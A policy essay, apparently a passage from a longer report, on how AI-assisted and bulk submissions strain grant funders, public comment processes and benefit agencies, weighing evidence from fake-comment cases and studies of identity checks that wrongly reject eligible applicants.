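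The same notice says NIH won't treat applications "substantially developed by AI" as the applicant's original ideas. That rule is much harder to enforce than the cap, since NIH can count applications but has to guess how someone wrote them. In Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded*, Rees says attempts to detect AI produce a huge number of false positives.

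The European Research Council (ERC), which funds basic research, set a stricter cap of one proposal per applicant in its 2027 program, according to UKRO's *ERC announces changes in its 2027 Work Programme*. Under that limit, applications can increase only if more new people apply or more people reapply every year. In April 2026 the ERC (2026) tried to limit repeat applications by adding a year to its bans on reapplying after a rejection. Its panels worked well with 50 to 150 proposals, but some now had more than 250, and asking researchers to wait until their ideas were ready had done little. If a panel meets for 40 hours, it has less than ten minutes for each of 250 proposals.

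A reapplication ban is a better hurdle than a long form. Someone who submits a half-finished proposal gives up the chance to submit a better one next year, and an agent can't reduce that loss. Someone with a strong proposal risks less. But researchers objected, and 13 days later the ERC (2026) dropped the longer bans for most of its grants. It kept wider restrictions for Synergy Grants and said it might still change the rules for later years.

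Wellcome now makes unsuccessful applicants to two of its schemes wait at least 12 months before resubmitting. For new themed calls, it may also cap the number of applications that go to review and choose them at random. The British Academy holds its lottery after review, among applications that scored well. Holding the lottery first can exclude most of the best applications. If a call receives 1,000 applications, 100 of them outstanding, and reviewers can read only 300 chosen at random, about 30 of the outstanding ones will reach them. With enough money for 50 grants, at least 20 would then go to weaker proposals, even if the reviewers made no mistakes. A lottery after review avoids this, but reviewers have to read all 1,000 applications.

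A lottery before review also needs a cap on applications per researcher. With a 30 percent chance per application, a researcher who files ten has a 97 percent chance of getting at least one through to review.

From October 2026, UKRI, the UK's main public research funder, will test having staff reject some applications before review, and it may require an in-person interview for higher-risk awards. It will also make more use of distributed peer review, in which applicants assess each other's proposals. This adds reviewers as applications rise and makes applying more work, but an applicant could also have an agent do the reviewing.

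### Good writing as evidence of quality

Reviewers could once take a careful, well-argued proposal as a sign that its author was capable and had worked hard on it. The best evidence that AI weakens this kind of signal comes from hiring.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers bid for short projects and send a written pitch. Before chatbots were common, a pitch that was one standard deviation more tailored to the job improved a worker's chances as much as cutting the bid by $26, a substantial advantage when bids ranged from $30 to $250. Employers had reason to value tailoring because it predicted who would finish the job. After chatbots spread, employers valued it much less, and it no longer predicted who would finish.

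Galdin and Silbert then used a model of the market to estimate what would happen if written pitches carried no information. Employers would hire the most able fifth of workers 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often. These results are simulated, and real employers can look for other evidence. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found that employers on the same platform did this. After the platform introduced a tool that writes pitches, the correlation between tailoring a pitch and getting an employer's reply fell by 52 percent, while the correlation between a worker's reputation score and getting a reply rose by 22 percent. They found no change in overall hiring or wages.

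The platform already had a cap and a fee. Free members could make six bids a month, and $8.95 bought up to 100, or about nine cents each. Limits like these can reduce the number of applications, but they don't make the writing in them more informative.

It's less clear what has happened with grants. Bulla and Mikula report in *When AI turns grant evaluation into a lottery* that only about 5 percent of proposals for the EU fellowships now score below the 70 percent quality threshold, down from about 20 percent. The proposals may have improved, or they may only read better. Either way, the weakest ones would not have won. The harder problem is choosing among the highest-scoring proposals. Science|Business reports that some with scores as high as 97 out of 100 went unfunded. If a different panel might have given the same proposal a 95 or a 99, chance is already deciding some awards.

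Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models*, used confidential applications from two large American universities to study whether AI-assisted proposals do better. They estimated AI use from the words in each abstract. Investigators' NIH proposals were about 4 percentage points more likely to win funding when AI use was high than when it was low, but the study found no such link at the National Science Foundation. Because it compared proposals by the same investigator, the NIH result doesn't just reflect better researchers using more AI. But investigators may use AI more on the proposals they work hardest on, so the result doesn't prove that more polished writing improves the chance of funding.

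The AI-assisted proposals also resembled recently funded work more closely. To check whether style alone explained this, Qian and colleagues had a model rewrite abstracts from 2021, and the rewriting barely changed how distinctive they were. This suggests that the ideas in the AI-assisted proposals were more conventional, which a reviewer impressed by clear prose could easily miss.

Rees and Wilsdon want funders to give less weight to the written proposal and more to the researcher's record, according to Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026). Records are harder to fake, but newcomers have short ones. On Freelancer.com, workers' reputation and other visible characteristics explained only about 3 percent of the differences in ability that Galdin and Silbert estimated. Scientists' records are probably more informative, but that would be worth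 testing before funders rely on them.

### Information requests and property-tax objections

Schmitz and colleagues report that Australia, citing a wave of AI-generated submissions, has considered bringing back fees for freedom of information requests. A $30 fee, for example, would hardly trouble someone with one important question, but 1,000 automated requests would cost $30,000.

The case against a fee is stronger for information requests than for most services. mySociety distinguishes between requests that benefit only the person who makes them and requests that also benefit other people. If an agency publishes its answer, the next person with the same question doesn't have to ask. A fee makes the first person pay for something that many others get free, so some useful requests won't be made. Giving everyone a few free requests a year and charging for the rest would avoid much of this,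 though the agency would then have to check who was asking.

The Dutch government took a narrower approach to objections against property valuations, which determine how much tax owners pay. Schmitz and colleagues report that a reform stopped intermediaries from collecting fees on certain types of requests. This reduces *B*, the payoff, for companies that file objections in bulk, but owners with a good case can still object.

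Limiting what intermediaries earn won't do much about owners who have their own AI agents, because no intermediary earns anything from their appeals. In Computer Weekly's *Flood warning*, Tom Loosemore, a partner at a consultancy, describes asking an AI agent whether his council tax band, which sets his local property tax, was fair. The agent replied that his house was in a higher band than all his neighbors' and offered to go further. He stopped there, but reckoned it could have prepared and submitted an appeal for one click and about 12p. An appeal with a 5 percent chance of saving £100 is worth £5 on average, about 40 times that cost. A small deposit, returned to owners who win, might prevent such appeals, as long as it was low enough for people with little money to risk.

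## Can regulators tell who is behind public comments?

People who comment on a proposed regulation aren't asking for money, so governments have had little reason to check who they are. But if officials treat the number of comments as a measure of public opinion, a company that the regulation would affect can gain a lot from false comments.

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a US federal agency that wants to make a rule must usually go through notice-and-comment rulemaking, which means publishing a proposal, letting the public send written views and evidence, and considering them before deciding. The Act doesn't require commenters to prove who they are or where they live, and many agencies accept anonymous comments. This makes some sense because an agency has to answer the significant points people raise, and a false name doesn't make a point less valid.

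### Fake comments in 2017 and 2019

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed repealing its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favoring some websites over others. The FCC received more than 22 million comments, and the New York attorney general's office later found that nearly 18 million of them were fake. Broadband companies had spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced over 8.5 million comments for repeal, or about 50 cents each. Many of the contractors hired to recruit real supporters made up people's consent instead. The investigation didn't find that the broadband companies knew about this. A college student who opposed repeal used ordinary software to submit another 7.7 million comments under made-up names.

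Two years later, as a test, Max Weiss, then a Harvard undergraduate, used a language model to write comments on Idaho's request for a federal waiver of some Medicaid rules. He submitted 1,001 of them through a federal website, making up 55 percent of the 1,810 comments received, then told the agency what he had done and withdrew them. People he asked to tell machine-written comments from human ones did no better than guessing, even though his model was primitive compared with today's.

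People use "fake comments" to describe three things that need separate evidence: text written by a language model, comments an organization sent in bulk, and comments submitted in a person's name without consent. A charity that sends 50,000 identical letters for members who agreed to it isn't deceiving anyone, and neither is a tenant who has a chatbot tidy up her letter. Using someone's name without consent is deceptive even if the forger writes a single letter by hand.

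### 20,000 emails to an air quality board

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in Southern California. In June 2025 its board voted on rules meant to move buyers from gas furnaces and water heaters to electric ones, partly by charging manufacturers a fee on each gas appliance. The board usually receives fewer than ten comments on an agenda item. It received over 20,000 opposing these rules, which it rejected 7 to 5.

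Most of what is known about the emails comes from a Los Angeles Times investigation, which Government Technology reprinted as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick, which advertises an "AI-powered" platform for advocacy campaigns. Klink is also a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of Southern California Gas, which opposed the rules. He wouldn't tell the newspaper who had paid for the campaign.

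CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said the company had contacted over half a million people from its database of advocates. If each supporter sent one message, about 4 percent of the people contacted responded, which seems possible if the company chose people who were likely to agree.

Agency staff had reasons to doubt that the comments came from the people named on them. One email thanked the agency's executive officer for opposing a rule that his own staff had written. Takemura, in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, reports that several messages also came from the same CiviClick address under different people's names. A bulk-mail platform might send messages this way for people who had agreed to it, so the shared address doesn't prove forgery.

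The staff then asked 172 of the named senders whether they knew about the comments. Five replied. Two said they had sent a comment, and three said they knew nothing about it.

Three of the five people who replied to the agency said they hadn't sent a comment, but five replies reveal very little about the other 20,000 comments. Even among the 172 comments, the false share could be anywhere from 2 percent, if everyone who didn't reply had really sent one, to 99 percent, if none of them had. People who discover that somebody has used their name also have more reason to reply than people who sent an email months ago and forgot about it. A Sierra Club campaigner separately reached four people on the list, who all said they hadn't sent anything, but his organization had supported the rules. The agency says it couldn't draw a definitive conclusion, which seems right.

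It could still get a much better answer by having staff pick senders at random and keep calling and writing until 100 of them had answered. If 60 of those disowned their comments, the true share of senders who would do so would probably be between 50 and 70 percent. Those who never answered might differ from the rest, so the staff would need to keep that group small.

There is even less evidence about AI's role. Clevinger told Takemura that CiviClick hadn't used AI tools in this campaign, though it offers clients AI that personalizes messages. The agency examined language patterns and metadata but didn't conclude that AI had written the comments, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*. The headline on the reprinted investigation makes a stronger claim than the article, which says it isn't clear how the campaign used AI.

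No one can show that the emails changed the result, either. The claim that they "almost certainly" influenced the board comes from unnamed agency insiders. Klink said the platform "made the ultimate difference", but in a sponsored article, where he had reason to boast. The board had other reasons to vote no. A US attorney had threatened to go to court over any ban or penalty on gas appliances, and Klink says almost 40 local governments opposed the rules. Many of the roughly 250 people who joined the meeting were worried about costs. The vote would have tied if one member had changed sides, so a small influence could have mattered. But even if 60 percent of the comments were false, the other 8,000 would still have been far more than the board was used to.

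### Ten disowned emails in the Bay Area

The evidence of misused names is better in the San Francisco Bay Area, although far fewer emails were involved. An industry group used the Speak4 platform to email members of the regional air board, asking for studies of the economic effects of the board's rules. A watchdog group obtained 85 of these emails through a public records request. According to the Sierra Club's *Advocates Call for Investigation into AI Campaign that Used Residents' Identities* (2026), the San Francisco Chronicle confirmed that at least ten used people's names without their consent. One of those people, Anthony Clewis of San Pablo, said the email in his name was forged.

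At least 10 of the 85 emails, or 12 percent, were false, compared with at least 2 percent of the South Coast sample. The Sierra Club is on the other side of this dispute, but its account of the emails rests on a newspaper's interviews. It calls the campaign AI-powered because Speak4 has AI features, but those features don't establish that AI wrote any of the 85 emails.

These emails went privately to board members, so the people named in them had no easy way to find out. It took a records request and a reporter's work to uncover the emails.

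### Sign-ins on a Washington tax bill

Washington State's legislature lets people sign in online before a hearing to support or oppose a bill. In February 2026, it was considering a 9.9 percent tax on personal income above $1 million, and opponents cited the sign-ins to call the bill the most unpopular in the state's history. Senator Victoria Hunt, one of the bill's sponsors, then found that somebody had twice signed her in as an opponent.

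GeekWire reported that Invest in Washington Now, a group that supports the tax, said it had confirmed more than 100 false sign-ins. A union official who also supported the tax learned that a sign-in made at 4:32 a.m. listed him as opposing it. Nearly 200 people contacted the chair of the House Finance Committee, April Berg, about the problem, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *WA lawmakers review duplicate sign-ons on millionaires tax bill*. The sign-in page had a CAPTCHA, so either software got past it or people entered the false sign-ins by hand.

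It's much less clear how many sign-ins were false. Berg told the hearing that an initial review had found over 19,000 duplicates, the Everett Post reports. Her official statement, Washington House Democrats' *Finance Chair April Berg on Public Comment Manipulation on the Millionaire's Tax* (2026), referred to potentially tens of thousands of cases of "fraudulent or duplicate data". A duplicate isn't necessarily fraudulent, since two people may share a name, and someone who isn't sure the first sign-in worked may try again. A duplicate also isn't evidence of AI, but the headline of Techdirt's *37,000 Fake AI Comments Mysteriously Oppose Washington State's Effort* describes the whole total as both fake and AI-made. A sign-in requires hardly any writing, so a simple script could submit one as well as a language model could.

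Removing the duplicates wouldn't have changed which side was ahead. FOX 13 Seattle found about 130,000 sign-ins on the list, and opponents put their share at 90 percent, or about 117,000. Even if all 37,000 fakes Techdirt reported were opponents, about 80,000 opponents would remain, against about 13,000 supporters.

*The Data Doesn't Support the Narrative* (2026), a post on the personal blog Unmitigated Risk, reached a similar conclusion from 123,289 downloaded records. After removing names that appeared only overnight, it found about 90,000 different names against the tax and 9,100 for it. It also found a burst of 934 sign-ins for the tax between 1 and 6 a.m. on one night. The timing is odd, and an advocacy group that checks only its opponents' names would miss any fakes on its own side.

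The blog's other tests are weaker. Full names vary so much that 934 real people who each signed in once could easily have no repeats, yet the blog emphasizes the lack of repeats among the 934 names as a sign of a prepared list. It also counts any name that appeared in the daytime as legitimate, so it would miss a forger who worked office hours.

### How much of this was AI?

| Case | AI-written text | Bulk sending | Names used without consent |
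|---|---|---|---|
| FCC, 2017 | Not needed | Millions of comments | Millions, according to investigators |
| South Coast | Company denies it, agency couldn't tell | Over 20,000 emails | 3 of the 5 people who replied |
| Bay Area | Platform offers it, use not shown | At least 85 emails | At least 10 |
| Washington State | Not shown | Suspected from duplicates and timing | Over 100, according to supporters of the tax |

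In every case, the evidence that AI wrote the comments is the weakest part. Wilson (2026), in *Legislatures brace for onslaught of AI-generated comments*, describes the Washington campaign as apparently the first driven by an AI-backed system, but the public evidence is about the comments' names and times, not whether AI wrote them.

One attempt to measure AI writing directly found very little. For Technology Policy Institute's *AI Isn’t Flooding FCC Comments (At Least Not Yet)*, researchers ran all 144 comments from two recent FCC proceedings, on telephone networks and satellites, through an AI detector called Pangram. It classified 131 as fully human and two as fully AI-generated. The other 11 fell in between. (Claude, an AI model, wrote the post itself, as the institute cheerfully admits.)

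Pangram classified two of the 144 comments (1.4 percent) as fully AI-generated, but with so few comments, the true rate in similar proceedings could be close to 5 percent. If Pangram wrongly flagged 1 percent of human comments, we would expect one or two false alarms among 144, which could account for both. It could also have missed some AI-generated comments. The institute acknowledges these limits and adds that the commenters were mostly companies, trade groups and advocacy organizations. Nobody was trying to sway the FCC with the number of comments, so these proceedings are a poor place to look for mass AI-generated submissions.

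One of the partly flagged comments shows why a detector's verdict isn't much use to a regulator. Embratel, a satellite company, submitted a long filing whose early sections looked human-written, while later ones, including a numbered list of proposals, looked AI-assisted. The institute thinks the company's lawyers drafted the core themselves and used AI for the more routine parts. That involved no deception, since a real company sent the filing openly under its own name. But a detector would pass a letter that a person had written by hand and signed with a stranger's name.

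### Checking that a comment comes from a human

In June 2026 Representative Clay Higgins of Louisiana introduced the *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would require federal agencies to verify "to the greatest extent possible" that a human submitted each online comment. Agencies would also have to label mass comments, meaning large organized batches with the same substance. They could post one sample of each batch with a count instead of every copy. Under its terms, the bill would not affect how agencies consider mass comments, and it would have GAO study how common computer-generated ones are.

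Labeling batches is sensible because it would stop a reader from mistaking one campaign for 20,000 separate letters. The human check looks much less useful because, like a CAPTCHA at a benefit office, it could block honest people who use AI agents and still let through someone who types comments under other people's names.

Posting only one sample could also make misuse of names harder to discover. People found out about the Washington sign-ins because the list was public. An agency that hid the other 19,999 names would need to give people a way to search for their own.

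California's SB 1159 became law on September 30, 2026 (GovBuddy, *SB 1159*, 2026). An AI system is now not a "person" or "member of the public" under the state's public records, open meeting and rulemaking laws. People may still use AI for their own comments if the volume is reasonably consistent with ordinary participation. The law also forbids knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person contacted a government agency.

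That prohibition rightly targets false names, but it applies only when AI is involved. If CiviClick didn't use AI in the South Coast campaign, as it says, the prohibition wouldn't have covered the campaign even if every name had been false. It might not have covered the 2017 contractors who made up people's consent either. Other laws on fraud and impersonation may apply, but it's strange to make this offense depend on whether the forger used AI.

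The law also lets agencies use AI developers' own tools to check for AI content. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's June analysis, *SB 1159* (2026), described these as tools for detecting generated audio, images and video. They may help detect a fake face at an online hearing, but that description doesn't cover text, such as emailed comments.

### Checking the name

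Email confirmation is the cheapest way to check a name. The agency sends a link to the email address on the comment and counts the comment only if somebody clicks it. This would catch a campaign that used people's real names and email addresses without telling them. But a campaign could invent the email addresses too, as with online petitions. The Washington State Legislature already confirms its online accounts with an emailed code.

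Asking for a ZIP code, as two specialists suggested to Planning Magazine, is even easier for commenters, but also for forgers, because a marketing database that has someone's name will usually have their ZIP code.

Full identity proofing would do much more to stop impersonation, but officials would also hear from fewer honest people who have no organization behind them. These commenters gain almost nothing personally from sending one comment, so even ten minutes with a driver's license and a selfie may make them give up. A company facing a fee on every appliance it sells has far more at stake and can afford to help thousands of supporters through the process. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club made a similar point to Planning Magazine, calling the cycle of AI comments and tighter checks a "race to the bottom".

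Some people also have good reasons not to give their names. A worker may want to tell a safety regulator what happens at a plant without the plant's owner learning who commented. Oakland Privacy, a civil liberties group that opposed SB 1159, pointed out that California's open meeting law for local government lets people comment under an alias. It argued that officials would probably have to violate commenters' privacy to find out which comments came from humans. A personhood credential might eventually let people prove they are human without giving a name, but agencies can't count on commenters having one.

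For bulk campaigns, it would be better to check the organizer. A platform that sends 20,000 emails should have a record of who agreed to each one, when, and what they saw before they agreed. An agency could require bulk senders to name their client and keep those records, then request the records for 200 randomly chosen commenters and contact those people itself. Honest individuals would not have to do anything extra, and a charity with 50,000 real supporters could comply easily. A dishonest firm could forge the records, as contractors did in 2017, but it would risk being caught when the agency contacted the people named in them.

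Officials can also write back to the supposed senders. Two county commissioners in North Carolina replied to CiviClick emails supporting a gas pipeline and learned that the people named as senders knew nothing about the emails. Replying to 20,000 emails is impractical, but officials can reply to a small random sample.

### Weighing arguments instead of counting them

These checks matter less if officials don't decide by counting comments. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that advises other agencies on procedure, holds that comments are not votes. In its 2021 recommendation, the Conference treats mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed comments as three separate problems. It suggests that agencies use software to group identical comments and let people whose names were misused ask to have the comment removed or made anonymous.

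On this approach, 20,000 emails saying that electric heaters cost too much contain one argument, and the agency has to answer it once. If one of them also contains a plumber's invoice showing that installation costs twice what the agency assumed, that email deserves more attention than the rest put together. The agency would need to check the invoice, because AI can fake evidence as easily as it can fake public opinion. But the agency can check it without knowing how many people sent emails.

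Japan's public comment procedure works in much the same way. Its Administrative Procedure Act requires agencies to consider the comments they receive and publish the results with reasons. Under government guidance, agencies should focus on the content of comments rather than the number. An agency can publish an organized summary instead of the full set if it makes the originals available.

Under Germany's federal Administrative Procedure Act, when more than 50 people sign the same submission or send copies of the same text in an administrative case, one named signatory represents the others. The authority can disregard signatories who leave out their name or address or write it illegibly. This spares officials from corresponding separately with thousands of people over a new road, but it leaves less room for anonymity than American practice does. The rule also depends on people sending the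 same text, so it may no longer apply if a language model writes a different letter for each of 5,000 objectors. Software that groups letters by argument could help, but officials would have to make sure it didn't hide any letter that contained a new argument.

Ignoring the count is harder for elected officials. The South Coast board includes local politicians, and it would be odd to tell them not to care what voters think. Washington's sign-ins have hardly any content to weigh, so legislators who ignore the numbers have little else to consider. Christopher Cabaldon, the state senator who wrote SB 1159, asked Planning Magazine how a mayor or senator can know "what really matters to the public anymore".

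Comment counts were never a good measure of public opinion. Brian Heywood, who leads a group opposed to the Washington tax, urged people to sign in against it. That is legitimate, but it means the total partly measures how well he organized. Public hearings have a similar problem. Sanchez (2026), in *What the data center votes mean for public engagement*, cites a study of 115 California cities in which the people who spoke at hearings were older, whiter, more often male and more likely to own their homes than their neighbors. He contrasts comments with ballots, where each voter is registered and each vote counts once.

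A regulator could survey 1,000 randomly chosen residents about a proposed water heater rule. If most of them answered, the result would be accurate to within about three percentage points, and a campaign couldn't change it by sending the regulator more emails.

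## Whom do stricter checks keep out?

An agency can ignore a suspicious comment without doing much harm to the person who sent it, but a benefit office that turns away an eligible family may leave them without food. Wrongful rejection is also hard to count, because some eligible people fail a check, some give up partway, and some never apply after hearing how hard it is.

### Failing a selfie check with a real face

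The best evidence on how often remote identity checks reject real people comes from the General Services Administration (GSA), the agency that runs Login.gov. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) analyzed results from 3,991 volunteers who each tried five commercial products in random order. The volunteers photographed their IDs and took selfies on their own, not in a lab (GSA, *Equity Study reaches 4000 participants*).

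The best of the five identity-verification products wrongly rejected 10.5 percent of the people it checked. Three others wrongly rejected between 14.3 and 15.8 percent, and the fifth 53.1 percent. People could be rejected at any step, for example because of a blurry photo, a failed license check or a poor face match.

One product rejected Black volunteers and people with darker skin significantly more often than its average. Another rejected Asian American and Pacific Islander volunteers less often than its average. The test for unequal treatment only detected gaps of at least 4.5 to 8.2 percentage points, depending on the product. Because it compared each group with the product's own average, a product could pass even if it rejected half of all volunteers.

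The true error rates could be higher than these because the results leave out people who abandoned the study midway, who were probably less comfortable with the technology. They could also be lower because the volunteers never learned whether they had passed, so they couldn't respond to a rejection by taking a better photo. The study didn't report how well the products caught impostors, so we can't tell whether the strictest one stopped more fraud.

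Vendors tend to report better numbers. Burris (2026) says in *Written Testimony of Jordan Burris* that in some high-risk populations Socure's models catch up to 99 percent of fraud and verify as many as 98 percent of legitimate applicants. Nextgov/FCW's *GSA testing finds variations in the accuracy of digital ID verification tech* (2024) reports that a GSA privacy document listed Socure among the study's vendors, but the published results don't name the vendors.

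### When most of the people rejected are real

Whether a check rejects more real applicants than false ones depends on how many false applicants there are. The table assumes 100,000 real applicants and a check that catches 99 percent of false ones. It compares Burris's best figure for wrongful rejections, 2 percent, with the best result in the GSA study.

| False applicants | False applicants rejected | Real people as a share of all rejections, if the check wrongly rejects 2% | The same share, if it wrongly rejects 10.5% |
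|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99 | 95% | 99% |
| 2,000 | 1,980 | 50% | 84% |
| 13,600 | 13,464 | 13% | 44% |
| 100,000 | 99,000 | 2% | 10% |

The two middle rows correspond to Burris's estimate that international fraud rings submit 2 to 12 percent of applications to the public programs Socure has studied. At 2 percent, the check would reject about one real person for each fake one, even with his best figures.

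In general, if a check rejects a share *r* of real applicants and a share *s* of false ones, it rejects more real people than false ones whenever

false applicants ÷ real applicants < *r* ÷ *s*

With a 10.5 percent error rate, that happens until there are about 106 false applicants for every 1,000 real ones.

The last row represents an attack. The check still rejects 2,000 real people, or 10,500 with the higher error rate, but nearly everyone it rejects is now a false applicant, so an official reviewing the rejections might wrongly conclude that it had become more accurate. The agency does prevent far more fraud for the same number of wrongful rejections. With the higher error rate, the check wrongly rejects about 106 people for each false applicant it stops in the first row, and about one person for every nine in the last. A strict check could therefore be worth using during an attack but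 very hard to justify three months later, when the attack is over.

These figures hold only if every rejection is final. If a good fallback route got 80 percent of the 10,500 people through, 2,100 would still be rejected, and the others would lose some time.

### Social Security's three-day hold

In March 2025 Aram Moghaddassi, an engineer at DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting group, said on television that 40 percent of calls to Social Security to change bank details came from fraudsters. Government Executive's *DOGE went looking for phone fraud at SSA — and found almost none* (2025) reports that the agency's 40 percent figure was actually the share of direct deposit fraud that involved phone calls. The share of calls made by fraudsters could be much lower. If there were 1,000 frauds a year, 400 of them by phone, and a million honest calls, it would be about 0.04 percent.

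That month the Social Security Administration announced that people could no longer file benefit claims by phone. It soon backed down and said that from April 14 it would accept every type of claim by phone, with new anti-fraud checks (Social Security Administration, 2025). Staff had to hold a claim for up to three business days while software examined it, and anyone whose claim looked suspicious would have to prove their identity at an office. The agency exempted disability claims after staff objected.

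The Social Security Administration's software flagged less than 1 percent of more than 110,000 claims. Only two had a high probability of being fraudulent, according to Nextgov/FCW's *SSA changes phone fraud policies after finding very little fraud* (2025). *Strengthening Identity Assurance* (Evangelista, 2025), an internal memo to the commissioner, put the number at zero. Evangelista, who ran the agency's operations, wrote that the hold had reduced offices' ability to process phone retirement claims on time by 25 percent. He recommended ending the hold, and the agency did so that month.

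If the hold delayed every claim by the full three days, it added about 330,000 days of waiting in total, or 165,000 for each highly suspicious claim. The agency also had over 140,000 retirement claims more than 60 days old. People had filed those before the hold began, so the hold didn't create that backlog, though it could have made it harder to clear.

Claims other than the two suspicious ones may have been false, since the software could have missed a thief with good data. Publicity about the checks may also have deterred other thieves. But the agency had no evidence of prevented fraud to weigh against the delays.

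The agency had a better case for checking changes to bank details. Between March 29 and April 26, its tools flagged over 20,000 Social Security numbers after a phone request failed a security measure. The agency estimated that this had saved $19.9 million. It also said that up to 72 percent of the people flagged hadn't tried again, which it took as a sign of fraud, but retirees who gave up wouldn't have tried again either. If 72 percent didn't try again, about 5,600 people did, and many of them were presumably legitimate.

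Still, fraud of this kind takes money from people who already receive benefits. NTD's *Social Security Misdirected an Estimated $2.2 Million in Benefit Payments, Audit Reveals* reports that an inspector general found staff hadn't always properly verified 25,638 callers who asked to change their bank details.

The agency tried again in July, with a plan for callers to get a one-time PIN online before doing routine business by phone. Axios' *Trump administration rolls out new Social Security hurdles, then says they're optional* (2025) reports that the agency said in a filing that it expected the policy to send 3.4 million more people to field offices. After AARP, which represents older Americans, drew attention to the plan, the agency said the PIN was optional and always had been. In August, Government Executive (2025) reported that internal policy still didn't match the announced reversal.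 "They change their mind daily," said Jessica LaPointe, who leads the field office workers' union.

### What happens when offices get crowded

Sending 3.4 million more people to roughly 1,230 offices would add about 11 visitors per office each working day. CBPP, a research group that generally favors broader access to benefits, estimated that the agency's phone restrictions would add nearly 3 million hours of travel a year. But travel may not be the main burden.

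*Who Is Screened Out?* (Deshpande and Li, 2019) studies 118 closings of Social Security field offices. It compares areas that lost their nearest office with areas whose office closed several years later. The offices help people apply for disability benefits but don't make the medical decisions, so a closing makes it harder to apply without changing the medical standard.

Applications in the affected areas fell by 10 percent, and the number of people awarded benefits fell by 16 percent. A typical zip code had 3.3 fewer applications and 2.6 fewer awards every three months. If the lost awards all came from people who didn't apply, about 79 percent of the missing applications would have succeeded, compared with about half of applications in general. But some people may have applied and been turned down because they didn't have enough help. The effect was largest for people with moderately severe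 conditions, little education and low earnings.

Deshpande and Li attribute 54 percent of the fall in applications to crowding at neighboring offices, only 4 percent to longer drives, and the rest to other difficulties of switching offices. Walk-in waits rose by an average of only 4.8 minutes, but processing took 3.4 days longer, and crowding also affected people who applied by phone. A rule that sends applicants flagged as suspicious to an office could therefore deter other applicants by adding to the crowding.

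Deshpande and Li estimate that the closings cost society 5.4 times what they saved, based on the government's own standard of who deserves benefits. But if only people with the most severe disabilities count as deserving, the closings saved more than they cost, because most of the people they deterred would not have met that stricter standard.

The study is strong evidence against assuming that people who give up probably weren't eligible, though its evidence comes from closing offices, which is very different from adding an identity check.

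### A missed call from the county

SNAP applicants in Los Angeles had to complete an interview, usually by phone, at a time the county chose. The county mailed them the appointment time and tried calling up to three times. In one large sample from 2018 and 2019, the county denied 33.7 percent of applications because the applicant missed the interview and 6.5 percent because the applicant was ineligible, according to NBER's *SNAP Eligibility Enforcement and Program Adoption*. Some applicants who missed the interview may also have been ineligible, but the county did not determine whether they were.

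*Administrative Burden and Procedural Denials* (Giannella, Homonoff and colleagues, 2023) describes a county's test of an alternative to scheduled interviews. The test covered 65,000 applicants who had used GetCalFresh, an online application service. Everyone got a scheduled interview as usual, but a randomly chosen group also received messages saying they could call a caseworker whenever it suited them.

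The offer raised approvals within the 30-day deadline by 6.2 percentage points, from roughly 48 to 54 percent. Approvals within five days doubled, from 14 to 28 percent. Only half of the people who got the offer called, so the benefit to those who did may have been about twice as large.

Letting applicants choose when to interview still raised the share who had received SNAP at some point within five months, but the gap had narrowed to 2.2 percentage points. Most applicants whom the standard process had denied or delayed seem to have received benefits eventually, often by reapplying, but they went without food assistance in the meantime.

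The flexible line kept working during an unexpected surge in applications at the end of 2020, and applicants with ordinary appointments didn't do noticeably worse after their office introduced it. Two of the researchers worked for Code for America, which runs GetCalFresh, but assignment was random, so that interest is unlikely to explain the results.

Giannella and colleagues found no loss of program integrity. Every applicant still had to complete an interview, and the extra approvals went to people who appeared eligible on their applications. A thief using an eligible person's details would also appear eligible, so the experiment provides little evidence about stolen identities. But it shows that an office can make a check much easier to complete without removing it.

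### How fraud hurts eligible people

Supporters of stricter checks reply that eligible people are often the victims of fraud. Maimon describes thieves who claim a tax refund before the real taxpayer files, and online markets that sell SNAP card details copied by hidden card readers. A family may discover the theft only when they try to buy food, and they can't count on getting the money back.

Losing benefits to a thief is a serious harm, and averages can hide it. But stricter application checks wouldn't protect a family from a thief who copies their benefit card, because the family has already passed those checks. Safer cards would help more. The argument for stricter checks is stronger for tax refunds and changes to bank details, where a false request can block or divert a real person's payment.

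Their second reply is that most people needn't notice the checks. Burris wants agencies to add extra steps only for applicants who look risky. If 92 percent of real applicants pass automatically, as he reports for student aid, and the other 8 percent face a check that wrongly rejects 10.5 percent of them, the agency wrongly rejects less than 1 percent of all real applicants, compared with 10.5 percent if everyone faced that check.

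However, the applicants who face the second check aren't a random 8 percent, and probably include more of the people whom credit files often miss, such as recent immigrants. If a risk score flagged half of one such group, over 5 percent of its real members would fail. Burris says broader data can fix this, which is plausible, but the evidence he gives isn't broken down by group.

Accuracy also varies a lot between programs. For student aid, AAUW's *Letter of Concern S. 4428 No Aid for Ghost Students Act* (2026) says only 0.4 percent of the applicants flagged by the first version of the screening were legitimate, though that figure may leave out students who gave up. Risk scoring also burdens honest applicants when it is slow. Social Security's software flagged few people, but everyone had to wait for it to run.

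Burris says that about $79 billion in fraudulent payments from three pandemic programs involved stolen or invalid Social Security numbers, and that this money was diverted from the people Congress meant to help. He also says the government has recovered only a few billion dollars of its pandemic fraud losses, which is a good reason to check before paying.

Fraud leaves less for eligible people when a program has a fixed budget. If an emergency fund has $10 million and thieves take $2 million, eligible applicants lose $2 million. In SNAP and Social Security, one person's false claim doesn't normally reduce what another person is entitled to, so taxpayers bear the loss. Large losses might lead politicians to cut benefits, though it's hard to say how often. They can also lead politicians to add checks that keep eligible people out.

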